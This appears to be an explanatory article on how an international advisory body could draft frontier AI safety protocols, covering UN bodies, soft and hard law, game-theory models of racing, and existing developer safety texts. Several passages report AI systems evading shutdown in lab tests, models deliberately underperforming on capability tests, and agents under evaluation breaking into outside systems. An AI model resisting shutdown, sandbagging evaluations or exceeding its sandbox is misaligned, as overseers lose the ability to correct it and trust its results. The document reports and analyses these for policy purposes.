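# Protocols and norms for frontier AI safety that an international advisory body could develop

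## What is an international advisory body, and what are protocols and norms?

An international advisory body is a standing group that studies a matter for several governments and recommends what they should do, but cannot impose obligations. Governments have relied on such bodies for decades in fields like radiation protection and food safety, but the idea is newer in artificial intelligence (AI). One proposal is for an advisory body to draft protocols and norms for the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems built on them. A norm is a shared expectation, written or unwritten, about how states or companies should behave. A protocol is an agreed written procedure that specifies who does what, when and with what evidence. At the end of 2026, no body has this whole task. Several do parts of it, and a United Nations (UN) scientific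 panel on AI has been working since March 2026.

### The working vocabulary

The set of frontier models changes within months. In April 2026 it included Mythos, a model from the American developer Anthropic that found software flaws human reviewers had missed for decades.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what people can make it do. CyberGym, for instance, tests whether an AI system can reproduce 1,507 known security flaws in real software. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), the UN body described below, noted in its preliminary report that the newest models reproduced 83.1% of these flaws, up from 22.6% a year earlier.

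A capability threshold is a level of measured ability at which stated precautions are required. For example, a developer might promise not to release a model to the general public if it can break into a major operating system without expert help. A safety framework is a developer's published policy linking such thresholds to precautions. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is one, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have their own.

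Leading developers have begun to hold back models, including Mythos, that cross their thresholds. But the Panel pointed out that the developers define those thresholds themselves, with no standardized evaluation and no outside verification. Each company therefore largely designs its own tests and decides how to respond to the results.

### One idea in six forms

On 9 July 2026 OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model to the public. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI had first limited a preview to "trusted partners" because the US government asked for time to assess the model's capabilities. A company has reasons to take such a request seriously, since it benefits from staying on good terms with its government. But a request alone gives the next developer little idea of which tests to expect, who will run them, or what result would delay a release.

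"Test a model before release" can take at least six written or unwritten forms, which differ in how much detail they specify and whom they bind. The wordings in this table are illustrations, not quotations from existing instruments.

| Form | "Test a model before release" in that form | If a developer ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Norm | Responsible developers test before they release. | Critics complain, and partners may lose trust. |
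| Recommendation | Governments should ask developers to test frontier models for dangerous capabilities before release. | Nothing follows automatically. |
| Protocol | Thirty days before release, the developer gives an independent evaluator the final model. The evaluator runs the agreed tests and files a report. A named executive records the decision and the reasons for it. | Everyone can see which step the developer skipped. A penalty follows only if a law or contract refers to the protocol. |
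| Standard | A valid test gives the model these tools and this many attempts, and the report states the margin of error. | The developer cannot truthfully claim to meet the standard. |
| Regulation | No company may offer a frontier model in this country without a test report. | The regulator can fine the company or block the model. |
| Treaty | Each state that joins shall require such tests of the developers on its territory. | Other states can hold that state to its promise. The developer answers only to national law. |

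A protocol sets out steps for particular people to take in a particular order, whereas a standard is a published specification for checking a practice or product. A protocol may use several standards, one for each of its tests. Diplomats also use "protocol" in a different sense, to mean a treaty attached to an earlier treaty, such as the Kyoto Protocol on climate change.

A protocol can set exact requirements, down to the day, without being legally binding, and a binding treaty can be too vague to require any government to change what it does. An advisory body can therefore write precise text and leave it to governments, regulators or customers to require compliance. Lawyers call written commitments without binding effect soft law. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI counts voluntary developer commitments, codes of ethics, technical standards and government-endorsed guidelines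 as soft law, and binding legislation and sector-specific regulation as hard law. In the Panel's view, a balanced approach would combine the two.

### What an advisory body can and cannot do

An advisory body can assess evidence, draft and recommend texts, convene the people who would have to carry them out, and publish its work under its own name. It cannot punish anyone or license a model, so developers do not need its approval to release one. It also has no right of inspection. If it wants to see an unreleased model or the raw results of a test, it has to ask, and the developer may refuse.

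Of these missing powers, inspection probably matters most from day to day, because good advice depends on good information. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wrote that even government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share, apart from some legally required disclosures. It contrasted this with medicines and aircraft, where independent assessment is routine, and concluded that assurance of AI safety depends largely on developers' goodwill. The Panel's own account of what Mythos can do relies on publications by Anthropic, which built the model, and by Mozilla, which used it to find flaws in the Firefox browser.

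The body cannot compel anyone to act, so it has to rely on its reputation, which it can lose by being either too political or too detached from politics. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who once negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes a "fragile equilibrium" in which governments need assessments that take account of political realities, and scientists need freedom from political influence to be believed. He argues that institutions that mishandle this balance lose authority and decline.

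### The bodies that come closest

The UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence was a temporary body formed in October 2023, whose members served in a personal capacity. Its final report was *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024). The members examined seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN and found that seven countries took part in all of them, while 118 countries, most of them in the global South, took part in none. They also counted 117 AI standards from the main international standards organizations by mid-2024, and noted that these organizations had not agreed on definitions of basic terms such as "safety" and "transparency".

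Their recommendations included an independent scientific panel, a policy dialogue twice a year, and an "AI standards exchange". The exchange would keep a register of definitions and of standards for measuring and evaluating AI systems, debate their quality, and identify where new ones were needed. This proposal came closer to drafting safety protocols than anything else the UN has considered, though the exchange would have catalogued and criticised standards more than it wrote them.

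The International AI Safety Report is a recurring review of research on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI. It grew out of the British government's 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026) summarises a February session on the 2026 edition. Asked what had changed since 2025, Bengio pointed to AI agents, systems that act through software tools to pursue a goal. They can now run for long periods, hold passwords, use the internet and interact with one another, which leaves less room for human oversight.

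Bengio also co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, and the panel's preliminary report cites the 2026 edition of the Safety Report for several of its central points, including the passage on developers' goodwill. The two assessments therefore support each other less than assessments by fully separate teams would.

### The mandate of the UN Scientific Panel

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is based on UN General Assembly resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which the Assembly adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025. The Panel has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years.

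Their task is to issue scientific assessments "synthesizing and analysing existing research". The resolution does not give them a laboratory, access to unreleased models or a right to see developers' test results. They produce one summary report a year, with thematic briefs when they think them necessary, and the report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". On a plain reading, the Panel may write that nobody outside the companies verifies their capability thresholds, but it may not recommend what those thresholds should be.

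The resolution also limits the Panel to the non-military domain. The Panel interprets this as excluding malicious use of chemical and biological technologies where it concerns the military domain, but it still lists such misuse by non-state actors among the questions with little evidence. This boundary would be awkward for a body writing frontier safety protocols, because a model that helps with a biological weapon is equally dangerous whoever uses it.

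The same resolution created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of up to two days where governments and others discuss cooperation and the Panel presents its report. The first took place in Geneva in July 2026. Two co-chairs write a summary of each meeting. The second meeting is due in New York in 2027, and its co-chairs are also to consult governments and agree "common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance. These will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, the UN's 2024 agreement on digital cooperation, during the Assembly session that opens in September 2027. The Assembly may also decide at that review whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue.

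The Assembly adopted reduced versions of two of the High-level Advisory Body's ideas. The dialogue meets once a year instead of twice, and its topics leave out the voluntary sharing of serious AI incidents, which the Advisory Body had wanted. The resolution does not set up a standards exchange.

### Safeguards and incomplete evidence in the preliminary report

The Panel released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, about four months after its first meeting, and a comprehensive report will follow in 2027 (United Nations, 2026). Parts of the preliminary report show that it was written quickly. The members stated that the text represents a broad consensus and that no member need endorse every point.

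The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wrote that no reliable methods exist for keeping control of highly autonomous systems, and that there is no scientific guarantee that an AI agent will follow its instructions. In laboratory settings, AI systems have violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Leading models are also getting better at recognising when they are being tested. A model that can recognise a test and deceive its testers could deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous capabilities, either on its own initiative or because someone told it to. This is a fundamental problem for safety frameworks as developers now use them, because a model that deliberately scores below a threshold would not trigger the safeguards tied to it.

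A developer's ability to limit misuse also depends on how it releases a model. The Panel rated that ability as the highest available "but currently insufficient" when the developer keeps the model on its own computers, and as "almost none" when anyone can download the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. The developer cannot withdraw a downloadable model after release, so the test before release is the last one that can affect whether the model is released.

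The Panel says governments face an "evidence dilemma". They can make consequential decisions now on weak scientific grounds, or wait for better evidence, which may come too late. The Panel observes that governing under uncertainty is normal, but that AI capabilities outpace regulation, a few actors build the frontier systems, agents differ sharply from earlier software, and some mistakes are irreversible. It considers the dilemma serious but not insurmountable, and describes ways to gather better evidence: tests in realistic working environments, methods for examining what goes on inside a model, and monitoring after release.

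It also wrote that most of the instruments governments need already exist and that the open question is how to apply them. This is consistent with its finding that evaluation methods are underdeveloped only if "instruments" means legal and institutional forms. Governments know how to require a test or an incident report, but it is much less settled what the test should consist of, and a protocol would have to specify that. The Panel found more than 40 types of AI governance instrument in use, most of them at the company level, and reported that they rarely include any measurement of their real-world effects. So there is little evidence yet about which of them a drafter should copy.

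In keeping with its mandate, the Panel did not tell governments which side of the dilemma to choose. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, did so in the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026), where he said his own lesson from the report was "Do not wait."

The line between assessing and prescribing is less firm in practice than the resolution suggests. In September 2026 the Panel issued a thematic brief on an episode that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises the brief's conclusion as "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". It also quotes a Panel member, Qinghua Lu, who points to practices in aviation, medicine and cybersecurity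 but warns that they may not be enough for more capable agents. Lu's statement, "We need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones", is close to a recommendation.

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that the Panel treated the break-in mainly as a failure of alignment, meaning a mismatch between a model's goals and its makers' intentions, when it should have examined the company's oversight. They argue that this framing steers readers towards technical repairs and away from corporate liability. The charge is partly unfair, because the Panel did name neglected cybersecurity practice as the immediate lesson. But it chose to reserve its gravest language for the agents' goals. Even a body that is not allowed to make recommendations can make some remedies look more natural than others by what it emphasises.

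### Who does what, and what nobody does

Assessment is the best-covered function, since both the UN Panel and the International AI Safety Report work on it. Developers do most of the measurement, alongside government AI institutes, which have formed a network, and some independent evaluators. Most countries lack the expertise to assess frontier models, which leaves gaps in what gets measured. For example, UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a November 2026 summary of another of the Panel's briefs, notes that users can get around safety protections more easily in some languages with little training data, a weakness that tests in English would miss.

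Technical standards come from bodies such as the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers and SC 42, a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. Discussion takes place at the AI summits, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-led association. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI described these venues as "thematic, partial and ad hoc" and suggested a UN platform as one option for continuous dialogue between developers, governments and scientists.

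None of these bodies has a mandate to write safety protocols for frontier AI on behalf of governments generally. The Panel is not allowed to be prescriptive. The Global Dialogue produces summaries and may produce some common understandings in 2027. SC 42 writes specifications for AI in general, and the Frontier Model Forum belongs to the companies whose conduct the protocols would govern. The closest thing to an opening is the statement at the end of the preliminary report that the Panel "stands ready to take on new tasks as set by Member States". The General Assembly would have to decide to turn the Panel into a body that drafts and recommends protocols, and the review that begins in late 2027 is the first scheduled opportunity to do so.

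## When is advice enough, and when are binding rules needed?

The General Assembly will not review the Panel's future until late 2027, but governments and companies are already asking for shared rules. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements at the Assembly's General Debate in September 2026. Four years earlier, only five delegations raised it. Some requests are for common definitions and test methods, which an advisory body could supply. Others are for limits on what companies may build, and it is much less clear that advice could achieve those.

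### Who is asking

Representatives of 170 countries attended the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026. Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's science and technology minister, and Rebecca Finlay, head of the Partnership on AI, co-led its work on safe AI. In *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI* (2026), they argue that developers should publish their safety protocols and release new systems only after independent tests against agreed thresholds. They want the UN to compile a "common reference baseline" from existing texts, such as the AI Principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and the commitments companies made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. They also want a formal channel to carry the Panel's evidence into the Dialogue before May 2027. The 170 countries have not agreed to these proposals.

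On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Norway and Finland published a joint statement, President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It has three requests:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation, and should give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
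2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN member states should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

The word "mandatory" is odd in a text that binds nobody, since only a law or a contract could make the testing compulsory. The institution in the third request would be stronger than a purely advisory body because it would help verify what states and companies do, but even it could not forbid anything.

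The Call had 22 signatories on the day of publication, from 20 countries and the European Commission. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 21 countries had signed by 22 September, and that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not. The list stayed open to other leaders after that.

On 23 September, the UN Security Council held its first formal meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI systems, though it had held formal meetings on AI before. France held the presidency that month. Its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, wrote in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle* (2026) that he called the meeting because OpenAI and Anthropic models had been involved in serious accidents that summer, although both companies had promised to make their models more secure.

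Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports what the four invited speakers wanted. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks, and for quick reporting of incidents. Yoshua Bengio asked for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way to report one. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face suggested that companies should have to share full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an AI agent did. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also wanted common test standards, but went further by proposing narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and systems for states to verify one another's commitments. The American representative, Michael Kratsios, warned that such dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward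 global governance".

### Choosing a test format

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps to sort these requests. Suppose two countries, A and B, want developers to test models before release, and each must choose a test format. Laboratories in A already use format X, and those in B use format Y. Each cell of the table shows the benefit to A, followed by the benefit to B.

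| | B uses format X | B uses format Y |
|---|---|---|
| A uses format X | 4, 3 | 1, 1 |
| A uses format Y | 1, 1 | 3, 4 |

This is a coordination problem. If both countries settle on format X, B gets 3, less than it hoped for, but it would get only 1 by leaving, so nobody has to police the arrangement. The countries just need to arrive at the same format, and a recommendation can settle that because it lets each country predict what the other is likely to do. They will still quarrel over the drafting, since each gains a point if the body picks that country's format. If the body seems to favor A, B may ignore it.

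Advice can be enough to get companies to adopt a common definition of an incident, since a definition is most useful when everyone else uses it too. It is less likely to work for incident reporting, because a company that reports an embarrassing accident harms its reputation and can avoid that harm by keeping quiet.

### The temptation to race

Now suppose the two countries must decide whether to require a costly precaution of their developers, such as delaying each release for extra safety work. A country that lets its developers skip it is racing.

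| | B is cautious | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A is cautious | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. If B is cautious, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by being cautious. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by being cautious. So A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both were cautious. A recommendation to be cautious doesn't change these payoffs, so both governments may sincerely agree with it and race anyway.

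Whether frontier AI has these payoffs is debatable. Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, reports that Bengio rejected the companies' argument that they are trapped, telling the Council that the race "is not a law of nature" but "the product of choices". This objection to the model is weaker than it sounds, because players in a prisoner's dilemma also have a choice. Any of them can slow down, but one that does so alone ends up worse off than if it had kept racing.

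Bengio's warnings about loss of control suggest a better objection. If a country that races alone runs a real risk of losing control of its own systems, racing alone may be worth only 2 to it instead of 4. Each country would then do best to be cautious if the other was, and would race only if it expected the other to race. Advice can help with that problem of trust. A scientific panel that convinced both governments of the danger would change the payoffs as they see them, which no recommendation to "be careful" could do.

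### How quickly cheating comes to light

Countries face this choice again with each new generation of models, and this repetition lets them enforce caution without a court. Suppose two countries start out cautious, and each vows to race permanently if it discovers that the other has raced. Let *d*, between 0 and 1, be the weight a country gives to the next round compared with the present one. At *d* = 0.9, a benefit in the next round counts nine-tenths as much as the same benefit now. *d* is lower when a country is more impatient or the next round is less likely to happen.

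A country that stays cautious gets 3 in every round, and the weighted total is

3 + 3*d* + 3*d*² + … = 3 / (1 − *d*).

If it cheats and the other side takes *k* rounds to find out, it gets 4 in each of those rounds and 1 in every round afterwards. That total is

(4 − 3*d*ᵏ) / (1 − *d*).

Caution pays at least as well as cheating when 3 ≥ 4 − 3*d*ᵏ, which rearranges to

*d*ᵏ ≥ (4 − 3) / (4 − 1) = 1/3.

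The numerator is what a cheating party gains per round before discovery, and the denominator is what it loses per round once the other side responds.

| Rounds before discovery (*k*) | Lowest *d* at which caution holds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.76 |
| 12 | 0.91 |

A government with a *d* of 0.7 would therefore keep to the precaution if the other side needed three rounds to discover cheating, but abandon it if the other side needed four. Faster detection makes the same advice more effective. This is a good reason to care about incident reports and independent evaluators, which can speed up detection as well as teach people about safety.

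Caution is also easier to sustain when the precaution imposes little burden. If racing alone is then worth only 3.1, the fraction falls to about 0.05, and caution survives a four-round delay at any *d* above 0.47. An advisory body with no powers would therefore do well to start with precautions that impose little burden.

Even when the condition holds, the countries may still race. If each expects the other to race in every round, neither gains by being cautious alone, so permanent racing is also stable. The countries then have two stable patterns to choose between, as with the two test formats. A recommendation can help them settle on the better one if detection is already fast enough.

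### Where the model fits AI badly

The calculation assumes that cheating always comes to light after *k* rounds and that nobody is ever accused wrongly, but neither assumption is safe. Barrot wrote that it would be naive to think governments know of every incident. Reuters' *AI Leaders Warn UN of Security Risks as Systems Grow More Powerful* (2026) reports that, on the day of the Security Council meeting, the Australian prime minister told journalists an OpenAI agent had got into a government website in June. That was an accident rather than a broken promise, but the public didn't hear of it for three months. A company deliberately breaking a promise would presumably try harder to hide it, and a skipped safety test leaves even less trace than a break-in.

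False alarms also do damage. If each round carries a 5% chance that one side wrongly concludes the other has cheated, caution has only about a 36% chance of lasting 20 rounds. The countries could agree on a milder response, such as racing for a few rounds and then returning to caution. This would make mistakes less damaging, but it would also deter cheating less.

The model also treats every round as alike. Many of the people most worried about frontier AI expect instead that AI systems will soon improve themselves and that a short lead could become permanent. If racing alone were worth 10, the fraction would rise to 7/9, and with a four-round delay, caution would require *d* to be at least 0.94. If the lead were permanent, the other side might also be unable to respond by the time it found out.

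The threat to race permanently is also hard to believe. A country that carries it out loses 2 points in every round and brings back the danger that the precaution was meant to reduce. Suppose mutual racing risks catastrophe and is worth −10 to each side. In theory, caution becomes easier to sustain, since the fraction drops to 1/14. But a government that believed racing was this dangerous would be very reluctant to carry out its threat, and its rival would know that. A punishment that does not involve racing, such as shutting an offending company out of the market, is more credible.

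Finally, more than two players are involved, and most are companies. If ten developers each have an independent 95% chance of keeping to a protocol, the chance that all ten do is about 60%. A government also does not bind the developers on its territory by endorsing a recommendation.

### For and against soft law

*Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000), by law professor Kenneth Abbott and political scientist Duncan Snidal, gives the standard account of why states choose non-binding texts. Abbott and Snidal treat hardness as a matter of degree and measure it in three ways: how strictly a text obliges its parties, how precise it is, and how far it hands interpretation and enforcement to a third party. A protocol from an advisory body could be very precise yet impose no obligation. They argue that soft law is often a sensible choice in its own right. It is easier to negotiate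 and leaves governments more freedom of action. It also suits cases where nobody yet knows how a rule will work out, because states can try it and revise it. Hard law makes promises more credible because breaking them has more serious consequences.

*International Soft Law* (Guzman and Meyer, 2010) argues that a binding rule adds little in a pure coordination problem. It also notes that sanctions between states usually destroy value, because the state that punishes suffers too. A softer commitment can therefore leave everyone better off where honest mistakes are likely.

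Ease of revision is the strongest of these points for frontier AI. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed proposals for AI treaties and found that researchers still regard evaluation as an immature science. Small changes in a prompt's wording can shift a model's score considerably, and the British government's AI institute has said that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. A treaty that specified today's tests could oblige its members to keep using bad ones.

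Soft law can also be quick. Leaders of 20 countries had signed the Call ten weeks after the Hugging Face break-in ended. The speed came partly from vagueness, since a promise to "explore" an institution commits a government to very little.

The main weakness of advice is free riding. Developers who follow a recommendation give up the 4 points, while those who ignore it keep them and still benefit from whatever safety the others achieve. Over time, even developers who were willing to follow the recommendation may become less so.

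The other serious objection is that a public pledge may falsely reassure legislators that a problem has been dealt with, and so delay the law that would have dealt with it. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that when OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies signed a French-led declaration in November 2026, a French safety group objected that it lacked enforcement. The strength of this objection depends on whether companies keep such promises. Barrot's complaint about the summer's accidents suggests that they sometimes don't, but a promise to improve security is too vague for an accident to prove that anyone broke it.

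### The case for a binding treaty

A penalty directly changes the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma. If a country loses more than 1 point for racing, caution becomes its better choice in a single round, whatever the other side does. If inspectors catch only one cheat in four, the penalty has to exceed 4 points to have the same effect.

A government can impose such a penalty on a company through national law. Penalizing another government is harder because no higher authority can collect the fine, so even a treaty depends on how the other members respond to a breach. A treaty with neither inspections nor agreed consequences would leave the two countries in the same dilemma as before. A good treaty can give inspectors a right of access, which shortens *k*, and settle in advance how members will respond to cheating.

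Scholefield and colleagues give three reasons, drawn from the researchers they reviewed, for preferring an international agreement to national rules alone. The supply chain for AI chips is global, so checking compliance will probably require several countries. The harms cross borders. And without an agreement, competition may push states to neglect safety. Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty that applies above a threshold of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Auditors would examine each model above the threshold, as well as the developer's information security and internal governance. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it judged the risks unacceptable.

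Compute is an attractive trigger because chips are physical objects made by a few companies. Inspectors have a better chance of noticing a very large training run than of seeing whether a developer is being careful. But compute is only a rough guide to danger, and the proposals disagree widely about where to set the threshold. Scholefield and colleagues list thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, so the loosest is ten thousand times the strictest. Any fixed threshold also goes out of date as developers learn to train equally capable models with less compute. One proposal has the parties revise the threshold at least once a year, and another paper suggests every couple of months.

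That pace is too fast for ordinary treaty amendments, which governments usually have to ratify one by one. Some treaties allow faster changes. Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, the parties can vote to tighten existing limits, and the new limits bind every party without fresh ratification. An AI treaty could make testing a binding duty and leave the content of the tests to a technical body, so governments would not have to choose entirely between advice and binding rules.

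Researchers also disagree about who should bear the burden of proof. Some in the review want developers to provide positive evidence that a model is safe before they continue. Another, Luca Righetti, expects that policymakers will have to show that a model is dangerous, and he wants tests clear enough to persuade the public. He reasons that a model that fails a test of dangerous capabilities is probably safe in that respect, while one that passes may still be harmless in practice. But failing is weaker evidence of safety if the model can recognise a test and fail it on purpose.

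Some campaigners do not want to wait for a treaty. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), written for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on AI risk, calls on every country to act immediately through its own law. It proposes licences before development and again before release, criminal liability for executives whose systems cause significant harm, and a halt to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Countries would also close their markets to companies that could not meet basic safety requirements.

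Strict market rules are more realistic for a country with no frontier developers than the prisoner's dilemma suggests. They do not cut its payoff from 3 to 0, because it has no company of its own to hold back. It may lose access to the products, but the larger its market, the more a foreign developer will do to stay in it. Such rules would do little to detect cheating on a halt to AI self-improvement, because the work happens inside a few companies, where customers cannot see it. The possible gain from cheating is also enormous, and the governments that could send inspectors have the most to lose by stopping first. Of the measures proposed in September 2026, a halt has the strongest case for a binding agreement with inspection, and it is probably also the hardest to negotiate.

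## What would safety protocols ask of the developers of frontier AI?

Apart from a halt to development, most of what governments and researchers want from developers is already written down. Since 2024, companies, governments and the European Union (EU) have produced several overlapping texts on frontier safety, so an advisory body would have little reason to start from scratch. The texts agree fairly well on which subjects a protocol should cover. They agree much less on what a developer should do about each subject, and hardly at all on how much risk is too much.

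### The existing texts

The oldest text is the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Sixteen companies, including OpenAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai, accepted the commitments at the summit in May 2024, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework. The commitments are now mostly of historical interest, but later texts follow their pattern.

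The most detailed text is the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's 2025 *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI). It has ten commitments for companies with the most advanced models on the EU market. The Code is voluntary, but following it is one way for companies to show they meet their binding duties under the EU's AI Act.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models for the British government, published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* on 12 October 2026. AISI presents the practices and controls it considers most urgent, but says it is "not seeking to mandate requirements". It hopes to work out best practice with developers, then turn some of it into formal technical standards.

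In China, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a safety organisation, published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025 as a model for developers to adopt. Concordia has since written another with Z.AI (formerly Zhipu.ai). The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) deals with models that anyone can download.

The Paris declaration came out of a meeting that French president Emmanuel Macron hosted on 9 November 2026. The signatories have published different versions, so anyone who quotes it should say which one they are using. The French presidency's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) both call for urgent results in "transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification". The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration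 on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) omits "verification" from that list.

The lists of signatories also differ. The Canadian page lists six states and ten companies. The Dutch page, dated a day later, lists nine states, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, but only nine companies, omitting the Japanese developer Sakana AI. The declaration stayed open to new signatures, which may explain the extra states but not the missing company or the missing word. The word is in the introduction, so omitting it changes nobody's duties, but governments do argue about words like it. As Stanciuc reports, the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury secretary took part in the meeting.

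### Which risks, and where the thresholds lie

A developer first has to decide what could go wrong. The Seoul commitments cover "severe" risks and let companies choose most of them. The EU Code names four that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation on a large scale. Signatories must also look for other risks and write scenarios of how each harm could happen. The Paris declaration concentrates on the first three of the EU Code's four risks and does not mention manipulation. An advisory body that wanted quick agreement could begin with the three risks on both lists.

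The next task is to set capability thresholds. Under the Seoul commitments, as the UK government summarised them, each company decides when a severe risk would be "deemed intolerable", with input from its home government "as appropriate". METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, reports in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that every policy it studied in 2024 used capability thresholds, for abilities such as helping to develop a biological weapon or automating AI research.

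The Code is stricter about the form of a threshold, although it lets signatories choose where each tier of risk begins. They must define the tiers in terms of measurable capabilities, and at least one tier must be above what the model can already do, so that there is always a further threshold to watch for. They must also explain why they consider the risk acceptable and leave a safety margin for what their tests may have missed.

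*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) goes further by proposing the thresholds itself. Its "yellow lines" serve as early warnings, and its "red lines" mark unacceptable risk. One red line for biology is "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents", which the framework pairs with two published benchmarks, WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench.

Every developer that adopts the framework has the same red line, which is an advantage over the Seoul commitments, but the line is still imprecise. WMDP-Bio is a multiple-choice quiz about hazardous biology, and a high score is weak evidence of how much easier the model would make it for a novice to obtain a pathogen. A usable protocol would need to specify what score crosses the line and give a reason to believe that higher scores mean greater danger.

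### Testing during training and before release

Companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised to assess risks before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. A company could meet that commitment with one round of tests in the week before deployment. The Code requires signatories to decide in advance what will trigger lighter tests during development, such as a date, an amount of training compute, a stage of development or a widening of access. They must also carry out a full assessment before release.

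Testing early has become more important. AISI wrote in October that risks now emerge "during AI development itself", before any release test. An agent that breaks out of a training environment can do damage even if the company never releases it.

The Code also requires testers to try as hard to draw out a dangerous ability as a realistic attacker would, and to reduce the chance that the model deliberately underperforms. These requirements are sensible, but two competent teams could meet them in very different ways and get results that can't be compared, so technical standards are needed. The Paris signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standardised format and to create a shared public repository. This may be the declaration's most useful promise for an advisory body, which could help design the format.

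### Safeguards against misuse and theft

When a test finds a dangerous ability, the developer can try to keep the wrong people from using it. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 survey from a British research organisation, describes five practices. Developers can filter dangerous material out of the training data, train the finished model to refuse certain requests, monitor how customers use it, and restrict who gets access. They can also evaluate the model before release, which helps them choose among the other four.

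Under the Seoul commitments, each company chooses its own safeguards. The Code gives a similar list of examples but also requires that safeguards withstand adversarial pressure, including attempts to trick the model or retrain it. A protocol could make this measurable by requiring a team of skilled attackers to spend a fixed number of hours trying to defeat the safeguards, and by setting in advance the maximum number of successful attacks allowed.

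None of this helps if someone steals the weights, because a thief can run the model without the developer's monitoring and can train away its refusals. The Seoul companies promised to invest in protecting unreleased weights from hackers and disloyal staff, without saying how good the protection had to be. Signatories of the Code must name the kinds of attacker they intend to withstand, including insiders, and match their security to that goal. The Code's measures include encrypting the weights and keeping a register of every device and location that holds them, but a company may substitute other measures that achieve the same objective. The Code leaves open whether a company should be able to withstand the intelligence service of a major state, which most companies probably could not do without government help.

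### Use inside the company

A model can be dangerous before any customer uses it. Developers use their best models internally for weeks or months before a possible release. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Mythos was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before its public announcement. During that time, a model may work on the company's code, perhaps including the code that trains its successor, while outsiders do not know the model exists.

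Maheshwari and colleagues found that California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU Code all require developers to plan for the risks of internal use. In Britain, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists weak controls on internal deployment, training and containment among ten gaps in the country's AI safety rules.

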